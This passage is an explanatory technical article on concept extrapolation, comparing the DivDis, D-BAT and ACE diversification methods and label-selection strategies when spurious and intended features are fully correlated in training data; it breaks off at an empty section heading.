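# How concept extrapolation depends on unlabeled data in which spurious and intended features separate

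## Background: training data that fits more than one concept

Concept extrapolation is the problem of extending a concept that a machine-learning system has learned from limited examples to situations those examples do not cover. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a standard illustration, in which a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels. The training photographs are all correctly labeled, but every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that responds to the animal and one that responds to the background would therefore both get every photograph right. They would disagree only on pictures like a cow in a desert, which the training data does not include.

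The labeled photographs are the *source data*. The animal is the *intended feature*, the property the designers want the system to respond to. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in training but is not what the designers meant. The two features are in *complete correlation* because they give the same label on every training example. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues observe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) that most earlier research on spurious features dealt with a milder case, in which the source data include a few labeled camels on grass and a method can give them extra weight. Under complete correlation, the source data contain no such examples. A *training-consistent hypothesis* is any classifier that fits the labeled training data, whatever it outputs on other data. The animal classifier and the background classifier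 are both training-consistent hypotheses.

Some learning methods handle this situation in two stages. They first learn several different training-consistent hypotheses (*diversification*), then use labels or other human information to choose among them (*disambiguation*). The first stage needs *conflicting examples*, inputs on which the candidate features imply different labels, such as a cow on sand or a camel on grass. These examples don't need to be labeled in advance, so a collection of unlabeled photographs is enough if it includes some of them. Researchers usually draw this *unlabeled set* from the *deployment distribution*, the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use (often called the target distribution).

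The *mix rate* is the share of conflicting examples in a set. If 1,000 unlabeled photographs include 60 cows on sand and 40 camels on grass, the mix rate is 0.1. Lee and colleagues use a similar term, "mix ratio", for a property of the source data. Their ratio is 0 when the source data are completely correlated and 1 when they have the same distribution as the target set. When the mix ratio is 0, the unlabeled set can still have any mix rate.

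### Why ordinary training settles on one concept without notice

Ordinary training returns a single classifier without indicating that another would have fit the data equally well. Which one it returns depends largely on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple functions. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each reducing the error on a few examples.

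In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. They also built an image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half predicts the label perfectly. Randomizing the digits reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while randomizing the photographs left it unchanged, which showed that the networks relied on the digits. Ensembles (several networks trained separately and then combined) did not fix this, so retraining alone cannot be expected to produce a network that relies on the other feature. On synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the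 label less well than the complex ones.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, for one small case, that a two-layer network learns a spurious feature before the intended one. The intended rule is the exclusive-or of two input bits, which neither bit reveals on its own. A third bit agrees with the label on all but a fraction λ of the training examples. The network learns the third bit exponentially fast. Once it classifies the agreeing examples by a wide margin, learning slows and the exclusive-or stays suppressed. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the number of input bits grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the agreeing examples and 0 on the conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the exclusive-or if the third bit carried no information. When λ stays constant, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually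 learns the intended rule but does not forget the spurious one. The few labeled conflicting examples therefore seem to matter a great deal, and a training set in which the spurious feature always matches the label has none.

Would more source data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels. A model *p* trained on *N* examples has the expected cost

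$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where *L(p)* is the number of bits needed to describe the model and *D(p)* is the average number of excess bits per label that its imperfect predictions cause. A complex feature with better predictions loses at small *N* and wins at large *N*, and networks in their experiments followed this pattern. Their scenarios concern features of unequal predictive power. Under complete correlation, the formula implies something less encouraging: the animal and the background predict the source labels equally well, *D* is the same for both, and no value of *N* ever makes the more complex model the cheaper one. A million more cows on grass change nothing.

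Simplicity bias is a tendency of particular training procedures, not a general law. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares the optimizers SGD and Muon on handwritten digits that carry a spurious pixel. SGD does better when the pixel is faint, because the digit is then the more dominant feature. When the pixel is bright, Muon does better because it learns both features at the same time. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports an approach that gets networks to use the photograph half of MNIST-CIFAR. But a network that has learned both features must still output one label for a cow on sand, and the source data don't determine which label is right.

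Nor does the usual safeguard catch the mistake. Engineers set aside part of their labeled data and test the finished classifier on it, but the cows they set aside also stand on grass. Lee and colleagues put the point formally. Take all classifiers whose expected error on the source distribution is at most some small ε. By definition any two of them make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so no score on source data, whether used in training or held out, gives a reason to prefer one. The background classifier passes with full marks. (The argument covers predictions only. A heat map of the image regions that drive a prediction can sometimes give a classifier away to a person who looks at it.)

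### From inductive ambiguity to concept extrapolation

AI safety researchers described this problem before these methods existed and called it *inductive ambiguity*. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retold an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. The network does suspiciously well, and the researchers discover that every Soviet tank was photographed in sunshine and every American one under cloud, so the network had learned to tell them apart by brightness. The story is probably a legend, but they also described a case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich remembered from his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to tell insects apart by the size of the bubbles in their microscope slides.

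Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect the absence of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user about it. In their sketch of how this might work, the learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, picks an American tank in sunshine from a large collection of unlabeled images, and asks for its label. The answer eliminates the brightness hypothesis. They also raised an objection to relying on the unlabeled set. Existing guarantees for such learners, they wrote, usually assume either a very simple class of hypotheses or test examples from a distribution that the learner can access during training, and they judged both assumptions far too strong for general use.

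A talk from the same institute, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), describes a version with simple hypotheses, called "Knows What It Knows" learning. For each new input, the learner compares the predictions of all hypotheses that have done well so far. If the predictions differ by more than a fixed tolerance, it declines to answer and receives a label instead. With a small finite set of hypotheses, or a low-dimensional linear class, it can with high probability avoid every serious error without requesting labels too often. According to the talk, the method works only for very simple classes, and the true hypothesis must be in the set from the start.

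Neural networks can represent far too many functions for anyone to list the plausible ones. Lee and colleagues therefore compare functions only by their predictions on the unlabeled set, and they treat two functions that agree on all of it as the same. This replaces an infinite space of functions with finite lists of predictions. But if no photograph in the unlabeled set shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the method treats "cow" and "grass" as one concept.

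The term concept extrapolation comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Oxford company Aligned AI, who arrived at the same difficulty by thinking about how concepts fail when the world changes. He calls this failure *model splintering*. Features that used to occur together no longer do, and a goal defined in terms of them no longer has a clear meaning. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as its example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain all occurred together. Medical advances have since separated these features, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to situations where its features have separated, while preserving as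 much of its meaning as possible.

Armstrong describes the repair as generating the possible extrapolations and then choosing among them. He calls these stages "diversify" and "disambiguate", names he adopted from Lee, Yao and Finn. His work has concentrated on the first stage, which has to come first anyway. He suspects that for a concept like liberty, there may be no unambiguous choice in the second.

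In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives an example in which the useful candidate features depend on the unlabeled data. Each training image shows either two zeros, one above the other, with the label "zero", or two ones arranged the same way, with the label "one". A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. But the upper left curve of the upper zero would also classify the images, and so would hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabeled images often pair a zero with a one, the useful candidates are the upper and lower digits. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates are different. So the unlabeled set helps determine which candidates there are, in addition to exposing conflicts between concepts that someone had already listed.

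Aligned AI also turned the tank story into a demonstration. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected images of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, and fine-tuned a pretrained image model on them. The model separated the training images perfectly. They then simulated deployment with similar but unlabeled images in which brightness and tanks were less correlated. The model no longer separated the images, and the end of its output scale that should have held tanks held more pictures without one. Their own algorithm produced a second hypothesis besides brightness. They identified it by looking at the images on which the two hypotheses disagreed most, and two such images were enough to show that it tracked tanks. The classifier for that hypothesis then sorted the unlabeled images correctly.

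The demonstrators claimed that gathering extra unlabeled data makes new and better hypotheses possible and shows what the earlier hypothesis had been responding to. The second claim is easy to accept because anyone can look at the pictures. The first is harder to assess because the demonstration presents sorted images without explaining the algorithm. One reader asked for technical details and said that without them he did not know what to take from the post. The reply pointed to earlier writing on concept extrapolation and a forthcoming paper. The demonstrators also assembled the unlabeled set themselves and included the variation that the training images lacked.

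### The formal problem

Daniels and colleagues, a group that includes Armstrong and Gorman, give an exact statement. There is a source distribution $p_S(x, y)$ over inputs and labels, and a target distribution $p_T(x)$ over inputs alone. A human concept $C$ assigns a label to every input, and on the source distribution it matches the given labels perfectly. Concept extrapolation is the task of producing, from labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples, a classifier $f$ that reproduces $C$ on the target distribution. Its error is

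$$\Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[f(x) \neq C(x)\big],$$

which nobody can measure during training, because the target inputs carry no labels.

Now suppose that $C$ is one of several concepts $C_1, \dots, C_F$. Writing ρ for the correlation between two concepts, Daniels and colleagues assume that for every pair

$$\rho_{p_S}(C_i, C_j) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_{p_T}(C_i, C_j) < 1.$$

The concepts always agree on the source and sometimes differ on the target. Because they agree on the source, $C$ cannot be identified from the source labels. Diverse generalization is a more modest goal: learn one classifier for each concept, so that a small number of target labels can then pick out the right one. The mix rate is the probability that at least two of the concepts disagree on a target input. With two concepts, the requirement that they sometimes differ on the target means that the mix rate must be above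 zero. With three or more, a mix rate above zero is not enough, because two of the concepts could still agree on every target input while a third differs.

The problem is difficult because the spurious and intended features are completely correlated in the source data. The assumption that they separate in the target data concerns what data someone has been able to collect, and no choice of algorithm can make it true. Lee and colleagues say that they use target data without a complete correlation to make the problem tractable. Benchmark designers can arrange for such data, but outside a benchmark, its availability depends on where the unlabeled inputs come from and when they arrive. In Franklin and colleagues' account of death, the features were absolutely correlated until medical science advanced, so no archive of earlier cases, however large, would have separated them.

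## How the methods use unlabeled data and then labels

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE are diversification algorithms. Each trains two or more classifiers to minimize the sum of two losses. The first is the usual loss on the source data, which falls as each classifier reproduces the given labels. The second falls as the classifiers differ more from each other on the unlabeled data. The algorithms define this difference in different ways, and each definition relies on an assumption about how often the intended and spurious features disagree in the unlabeled data.

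A small example illustrates these assumptions. Suppose the unlabeled set has 100 photographs, each with two binary features: *c* is 1 for a camel and 0 for a cow, and *s* is 1 for a sand background and 0 for grass. The label 1 means "camel". Forty photographs show camels on sand and forty show cows on grass, so *c* and *s* agree on 80 of them. Ten show camels on grass and ten show cows on sand, which makes 20 conflicting examples and a mix rate of 0.2. One classifier has already learned to output *s*, and we want the second to output *c*. If an algorithm's loss is lower when the second classifier outputs something else, training can move it away from *c*.

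### DivDis: independent predictions

Lee and colleagues built DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate) as a single neural network with several *heads*. The heads share the main body of the network, which turns a photograph into a list of features. Each head is a small final layer that turns those features into a label.

The obvious way to make two heads differ is to reward opposite answers. Lee and colleagues reject this. If one head simply reverses every answer of another on the unlabeled set, the two disagree everywhere and still rely on the same feature. They train for statistical independence instead, so that knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The quantity they reduce is the *mutual information* between each pair of heads,

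$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\big),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the answer of head $f_i$ on an unlabeled input. To the left of the bars is how often each pair of answers occurs, and to the right is how often it would occur if the heads were independent. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. With balanced labels, mutual information is one bit when the heads always agree and also one bit when they always disagree, so a reversed copy gains nothing.

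Independence has a cheap solution, however. A head that outputs "camel" for every unlabeled photograph is independent of every other head. DivDis therefore has a second penalty, which compares the share of each label in a head's answers with a share *p(y)* that the engineers choose, usually the one in the source data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

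The complete objective adds three losses, each summed over all heads or all pairs of heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the source labels and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are settings. Each training step takes one batch of source data and one batch of unlabeled data, and costs about twice as much as an ordinary step. In a two-dimensional test problem, both heads first learned nearly the same function. For about 100 steps the source loss fell while the mutual information rose, and only then did the heads separate.

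In the example, the background head and the animal head both answer "cow" on 40% of the photographs and both answer "camel" on another 40%. They split one way on 10% and the other way on 10%. Each head outputs each label half the time, so independence would put 25% in every cell. The mutual information is

$$0.8\,\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.2\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

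A second head that copied the background would score 1 bit, so the loss pushes it away from copying and toward the animal. But a head that labeled every animal correctly would still score 0.28 bits, so the loss would keep pushing it beyond the correct labeling. Mutual information reaches zero when the heads disagree on 50 of the 100 photographs. A head could reach that point by following the animal on all 20 conflicting photographs and mislabeling 15 of the camels on sand and 15 of the cows on grass. Its labels would still be split 50:50, so the second penalty would also stay at zero.

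### D-BAT: contradicting the first model

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reward the plain disagreement that Lee and colleagues avoid. Their algorithm, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), uses separate models and trains them one after another. The first model, *h₁*, gets ordinary training. The second, *h₂*, minimizes its source loss plus a weight α times an agreement term, which for an unlabeled input *x* is

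$$\mathcal{A}_x(h_1, h_2) = -\log\Big(p_{h_1}^{(0)}\,p_{h_2}^{(1)} + p_{h_1}^{(1)}\,p_{h_2}^{(0)}\Big).$$

Here $p_{h}^{(y)}$ is the probability that model *h* assigns to label *y*. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each sampled its label from its own probabilities.

The justification is a worst-case argument. Nobody can measure the error of *h₁* on the unlabeled data. But suppose some classifier is as good as possible on both the source and the target. That classifier is one of the training-consistent hypotheses, so the error of *h₁* can be no larger than its disagreement with whichever training-consistent hypothesis differs from it most:

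$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_{\text{true}}) \le \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}^\star} \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_2),$$

where $\mathcal{H}^\star$ is the set of training-consistent hypotheses. Training *h₂* to disagree as much as it can is a search for that maximum. The bound is sound, but the hypothesis that reaches the maximum need not be one that anybody meant.

Suppose both classifiers in the example are 99% confident in every answer. On a conflicting photograph, the probability that they give different labels is about 0.98, and the agreement term (with natural logarithms) is 0.02. On a photograph where the features agree, the probability is about 0.02 and the term is 3.92. The right partner's terms therefore add up to 80 × 3.92 ≈ 314 on the agreeing photographs and 0.4 on the 20 conflicting ones. A partner that contradicted the background head on all 100 photographs would have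 a total of 2.

D-BAT comes with a theorem about when contradiction does yield a second feature. Theorem 3.1 assumes a source distribution with two binary features *C* and *S* and a label *Y*, in which *C* = *S* = *Y* always holds and 0 and 1 are equally likely. A first model has learned to output *c*. The unlabeled data lie outside the source distribution, and the proof takes them to be the two conflicting combinations with equal weight. The expected agreement is then

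$$\tfrac12\big[-\log P_2(Y{=}0 \mid C{=}1, S{=}0) - \log P_2(Y{=}1 \mid C{=}0, S{=}1)\big],$$

which is lowest when the second model answers 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In both cases that answer is *s*. The second model must also match the first on the source data, where *c* and *s* are the same, so it outputs *s* everywhere and ignores *c*. (The theorem starts from a model that uses *c* and the cow example from one that uses *s*, but the argument is symmetric.)

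Pagliardini and colleagues say that the proof relies crucially on unlabeled data with the features in new combinations, which they call *counterfactual correlations*. Both new combinations, camels on grass and cows on sand, matter. If the unlabeled photographs included camels on grass but no cows on sand, a partner for the background head could answer "camel" whenever a picture showed either a camel or sand. It would fit every source label and contradict the background head on every conflicting photograph available, but still mislabel cows on sand. The theorem's unlabeled data also contain no agreeing inputs, so they correspond to the 20 conflicting photographs without the other 80.

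Pagliardini and colleagues criticize mutual information using a two-dimensional problem adapted from Lee and colleagues, in which the horizontal and vertical coordinates predict the source labels equally well. They fixed one classifier to use one coordinate and drew unlabeled points only from the regions where the coordinates conflict. Maximizing disagreement then selected a second classifier that used the other coordinate, while minimizing mutual information selected a diagonal line that mixed the two. They concluded that mutual information was theoretically the wrong measure. Lee and colleagues, however, had drawn their unlabeled points from all four quadrants. Across all four, the coordinates are independent and the correct pair of classifiers has zero mutual information, so each team had shown that its own loss suits its own unlabeled data.

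### ACE: disagreeing only where it is plausible

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to reward disagreement on only some of the unlabeled inputs. The engineers supply a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabeled inputs on which they believe the concepts disagree.

With two heads there are two ways to disagree. Head 1 can answer 0 while head 2 answers 1, or the reverse. For each of these patterns, ACE computes the probability that each unlabeled input belongs to it. For the pattern (0,1), that is the probability head 1 gives to label 0 times the probability head 2 gives to label 1. It then selects the *k* inputs with the highest values, where *k* is by default half of $\bar r$ times the number of unlabeled inputs, and treats the pattern as if it were the correct answer for them:

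$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{Top}_k(0,1)}\big[\ell(0 \mid x_i, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x_i, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{Top}_k(1,0)}\big[\ell(1 \mid x_i, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x_i, \theta_2)\big].$$

Here ℓ(*y* | *x*, θ) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head with parameters θ assigns to label *y*. ACE selects inputs again after each update. The heads start with small accidental differences, and training makes them disagree confidently on the inputs where they already differ most. The bound starts at zero and rises to its full value during training, so the earliest rounds use only the clearest cases.

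With a bound of 0.2 in the example, *k* is 10 for each pattern. The ten camels on grass have the highest values for "background head says cow, animal head says camel", and the ten cows on sand have the highest values for the opposite pattern. Both heads already give these answers, so the loss is zero if they are fully confident and about 0.04 at 99% confidence. The 80 photographs on which the heads agree do not enter the sum. A smaller bound leaves the loss unchanged. With a bound of 0.5, *k* is 25, and ACE has to fill each list with 15 photographs on which the heads rightly agree. At 99% confidence, the loss rises to about 5.6.

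Daniels and colleagues prove in general that, with two heads, the correct pair minimizes the ACE loss exactly when the bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's true share. If the 20 conflicting photographs were 18 camels on grass and 2 cows on sand, splitting a 0.2 bound evenly would require ten cows on sand and penalize the correct pair. For unbalanced data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that pools both patterns and selects the most probable cases overall.

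### What the losses leave open

The table shows the three losses for four possible partners of the background head, all fully confident. For D-BAT, it gives the number of photographs that incur a penalty, and for ACE, the number that do so among the 20 the algorithm selects with a bound of 0.2.

| Second head | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: penalized, of 100 | ACE: penalized, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
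| Copies the background | 1 bit | 100 | 20 |
| Follows the animal | 0.28 bits | 80 | 0 |
| Follows the animal, but mislabels 30 agreeing photographs | 0 bits | 50 | 0 |
| Contradicts the background head everywhere | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The animal head is not the unique minimum in any column. DivDis scores lowest for the head with 30 mistakes and D-BAT for the head that contradicts everything, while ACE gives three of the four heads the same score. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answer must minimize their loss, but that other answers may minimize it too. The correct answer also trivially minimizes the ordinary training loss on the source data.

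So something else must rule out the wrong partners, and the source loss does part of the work. If photographs contained nothing but the two bits *c* and *s*, an unlabeled camel on sand would be identical to a labeled one, and a head could not mislabel one without mislabeling the other. Let *q* be the probability that the second head gives the wrong label on these familiar combinations, and suppose it follows the animal on the conflicting ones. For DivDis, the mutual information is zero at *q* = 0.375. Going higher would increase both losses, so even an enormous λ₁ leaves the right label ahead. For D-BAT, weighting the source and unlabeled averages as 1 to α, the sum is lowest at

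$$q = \frac{0.8\,\alpha}{1 + 0.8\,\alpha},$$

which stays below one half as long as α is less than 1.25. At α = 1 the second model would be only 56% sure of its training labels, and at α = 0.0001 the distortion would be negligible. Pagliardini and colleagues in fact used values from 1 down to 0.000001. They chose small ones where the unlabeled data resembled the source data, because strong disagreement there could force the second model into errors.

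Real photographs contain far more than two bits, and the unlabeled ones may come from a different camera or season. A network that can tell the two collections apart can mislabel the unlabeled camels on sand without increasing its source loss. Pagliardini and colleagues say the main limitation of D-BAT is that it fails when telling the source data from the unlabeled data is easier than learning a second feature. They also found that larger networks learn such shortcuts more readily. Daniels and colleagues report that ACE heads may also learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

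Daniels and colleagues do give a reason to expect better from ACE. Because it trains on definite labels rather than probabilities, it pushes the boundary between "cow" and "camel" into regions with few photographs. If human concepts also have their boundaries in such regions, the heads should learn those concepts instead of mixtures. Daniels and colleagues link this assumption to the hypothesis that different minds tend to form the same natural categories.

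The example also assumed that the first classifier relies purely on the background. Simplicity bias often produces such a classifier, but when neither feature is much simpler than the other, ordinary training may settle on a blend of both. D-BAT then trains its second model to contradict the blend. Daniels and colleagues measured the effect on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell land birds from waterbirds. They used the standard version, which includes some labeled birds on the wrong background. D-BAT's accuracy on the birds averaged 60.2% and varied widely between runs. Accuracy rose to 89.6% when they trained the first model on the correct background labels.

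### Results under complete correlation

The main DivDis results date from 2022 and 2023. Lee and colleagues removed every bird on a mismatched background from the Waterbirds training data and called the result Waterbirds-CC, for complete correlation. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst. A classifier that uses only the background scores zero on this measure, even if its average accuracy is high.

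DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, while a plain ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%. Adding DivDis's label-based selection to the plain ensemble raised its result to only 36.0%, because labels cannot select a hypothesis that no member of the ensemble has learned. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from training the heads to differ on the unlabeled images. The label-balance penalty also contributed, since DivDis reached 77.5% without it.

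With only 4 labeled target images, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods given 128. One of these added the labeled images to the training set. The other retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network, on a set with equal numbers from every combination of bird and background. But neither method used the unlabeled images, which were unusually favorable. Lee and colleagues took them from the benchmark's validation set, in which half of the birds are on the wrong background. According to figures that Daniels and colleagues later compiled, the correct pair of heads has zero mutual information at this mix rate. So on Waterbirds-CC, the DivDis loss does not conflict with the right answer, as it did by 0.28 bits in the example.

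Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on MNIST-CIFAR, whose images join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Their unlabeled images combined the two halves at random. When digit and photograph were completely correlated in the labeled data, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on the photographs, while ordinary training and two methods for milder spurious correlations did no better than chance. In 2022, Pagliardini and colleagues reported that the better of D-BAT's two models reached 73.3% on their version of the task, against 50.0% for ordinary training. When the second half was a picture of clothing, it reached 94.8%, against 52.9%. D-BAT succeeded on the clothing test even though the features agreed on about half of the unlabeled images, where its loss penalized the right answer. Training can still pass through good solutions when the minimum of a loss is in the wrong place, particularly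 if the loss has a small weight.

DivDis had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on one of four tasks that Lee and colleagues built by pairing attributes in celebrity photographs. With wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the spurious feature, it scored 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training. The number of heads also matters. In a task with four images in a grid, each perfectly predictive of the label, four heads recovered every feature better than two did, but reached only 53.4% accuracy on the hardest one, where guessing gives 50%.

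Their most realistic test used chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of the sick patients had already been treated with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers measured how well each classifier ranked sick patients without a drain above healthy patients. Ordinary training scored 0.717 and DivDis 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To get this small gain, the researchers selected equal numbers of unlabeled X-rays with and without drains, which requires someone to have already identified the drain as a problem.

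### Choosing among the heads

Once the heads differ, choosing one is a much smaller problem than training a classifier. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose, and note that if a method finds the best head, the choice of method affects only the amount of human effort.

*Active querying* ranks the unlabeled inputs by how far apart the heads' outputs are,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

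and asks a person to label the top *m*. The head with the most correct answers wins. In the example, with a background head and an animal head, the 20 conflicting photographs tie for first place, and a label for any one of them settles the matter. On MNIST-CIFAR a single label was enough in practice.

*Random querying* labels *m* inputs chosen without regard to the heads. Its advantage is that people can do the labeling in advance, before any training. Its weakness is that labels on agreeing inputs are useless for the choice, since both heads get them right. If a share *r* of the inputs is conflicting, the probability that *m* random labels include no conflicting example is

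$$(1 - r)^m.$$

Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default. At a mix rate of *r* = 0.1, a random sample of 16 contains no conflicting examples 18.5% of the time. At *r* = 0.01, this happens 85% of the time. Both heads then score perfectly on the labels, and the engineers can only choose between them at random. Reducing the risk of such a sample to 5% takes 29 random labels at *r* = 0.1 and 299 at *r* = 0.01.

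These figures assume that one head is always right. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect heads. To pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. If the best head is perfect and the other uses the spurious feature, Δ equals the mix rate. For two heads and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 880 labels at a mix rate of 0.1 and almost 88,000 at 0.01. The bound is very loose for clean heads, where one conflicting label decides. For heads that make many mistakes of other kinds, the simple count of 29 or 299 is too optimistic. MNIST-CIFAR gives a hint of this. Half of its unlabeled images are conflicting, so five random labels would miss them all only 3% of the time, yet the authors report success with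 a budget of 32. Imperfect heads are the likely reason.

Active querying requests labels for examples on which the heads disagree, so the rarity of those examples is less of a problem. But it depends on the first stage having found the right disagreement. One head in the table follows the animal but mislabels 30 of the photographs in which animal and background agree. It differs from the background head on 50 photographs, and the background head is right on 30 of those, so labels from this group will usually favor the background head. The background head is also more accurate overall, with 80 of the 100 photographs right compared with 70, but neither head is the animal classifier that the engineers wanted.

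The third option needs no target labels. Visualization tools such as Grad-CAM highlight the regions of an image that influence a head's output. On an MNIST-CIFAR training image, both heads give the same correct label, but the highlights fall on the digit for one and on the photograph for the other. A person who knows that the label should depend on the photograph can choose between the heads after looking at a single image. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison for datasets that already include outlines of the relevant objects. The technique works when the features occupy different parts of the image. In another test, Pagliardini and colleagues used the color and shape of a digit as competing features. These cover the same pixels, so highlighting them would do little to show which one a model relies on.

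Counts of 4 or 16 labels include only those used to choose a head, not any used to tune settings such as λ₁ or decide when to stop training. Lee and colleagues argued that labeled source data suffice for tuning DivDis, because on Waterbirds the settings with the best source accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy on the target. But they used the standard version of Waterbirds, whose source data include some birds on mismatched backgrounds. Daniels and colleagues object that when the spurious and intended features are completely correlated in the source data, a head that has learned only the spurious feature has perfect source accuracy. In their experiments, the loss on held-out source data was uncorrelated with DivDis's target performance. They tune all their methods on held-out source and unlabeled data together, without target labels, and for ACE this combined loss tracked target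 accuracy almost perfectly. They do use target labels afterward to match each head to a concept before scoring it, so their results measure diversification alone and do not test how many labels a user would need to choose a head.

### Asking for labels with a single model

A single classifier might be able to request a few valuable labels without any diversification, through *active learning*, in which a model selects the unlabeled inputs that a person should label next. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest version in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. They trained an image model on a small labeled set, requested labels for the inputs on which it was least confident, added these to the labeled set, and repeated the process.

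On Waterbirds, with 5% of the training birds on the wrong background, this raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points over random selection for the same number of labels. It needed only a fifth of the labels to reach random selection's final accuracy. The model selected mismatched birds for labeling far more often than chance would predict, although the researchers had not specified that backgrounds mattered. The advantage over random selection grew as the researchers made mismatched birds rarer. On their dataset of real photographs, in which photos with people tended to show buildings and photos without people tended to show trees, the gain was only 2 points.

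These results required pretraining, meaning earlier training on a large general collection of images. Models without it gained nothing from choosing which examples to have labeled, and some did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already represents the bird and the background separately. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal features to identify all four combinations of bird and background. It was right 40% of the time with pretrained features and 31% with untrained ones, where chance is 25%. The difference supports their suggestion but seems too small to be the full explanation. Even with pretraining, choosing examples by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random on tissue samples and satellite images, which differ greatly from everyday photographs.

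*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains how the approach can fail. In a toy problem, an intended feature determines the label and a spurious feature is strongly correlated with it. A model that has learned the spurious feature is wrong with high confidence over a large region, so the method never selects the examples whose labels would correct it. This is compatible with the results of Tamkin and colleagues if their pretrained models still responded to both features, because a bird on a mismatched background would then push the output toward both labels and lower confidence. A model that responds only to the background would confidently classify a land bird on water as a water bird.

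Heads can disagree even when each is confident. For a photograph of a cow on sand, an animal head and a background head can each be 99% confident in conflicting answers, and the conflict shows that the photograph is worth labeling. Ordinary ensembles don't provide this signal when all their members have learned the same shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on five kinds of object, then tested them on images of unfamiliar kinds. Plain ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, whereas D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7, and their accuracy on the familiar kinds was less than one percentage point lower.

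The methods also differ in how they use a label once they have it. DivDis uses it only to pick a head, with no further training. Active learning usually adds it to the training set, where a handful of conflicting examples may be outweighed by thousands of others. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) proposes using the requested labels to change the model's prior, its starting preference among hypotheses, and argues that this has more effect in deep networks than treating them as ordinary extra data. The proposal could make each label more useful, but it does not address which examples to request. Tamkin and colleagues note that a model can request labels only for inputs in its unlabeled pool. If the pool contains no cow on sand, the model cannot request a label for one, whether its heads are confident or uncertain.

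## How the share of conflicting examples decides the result

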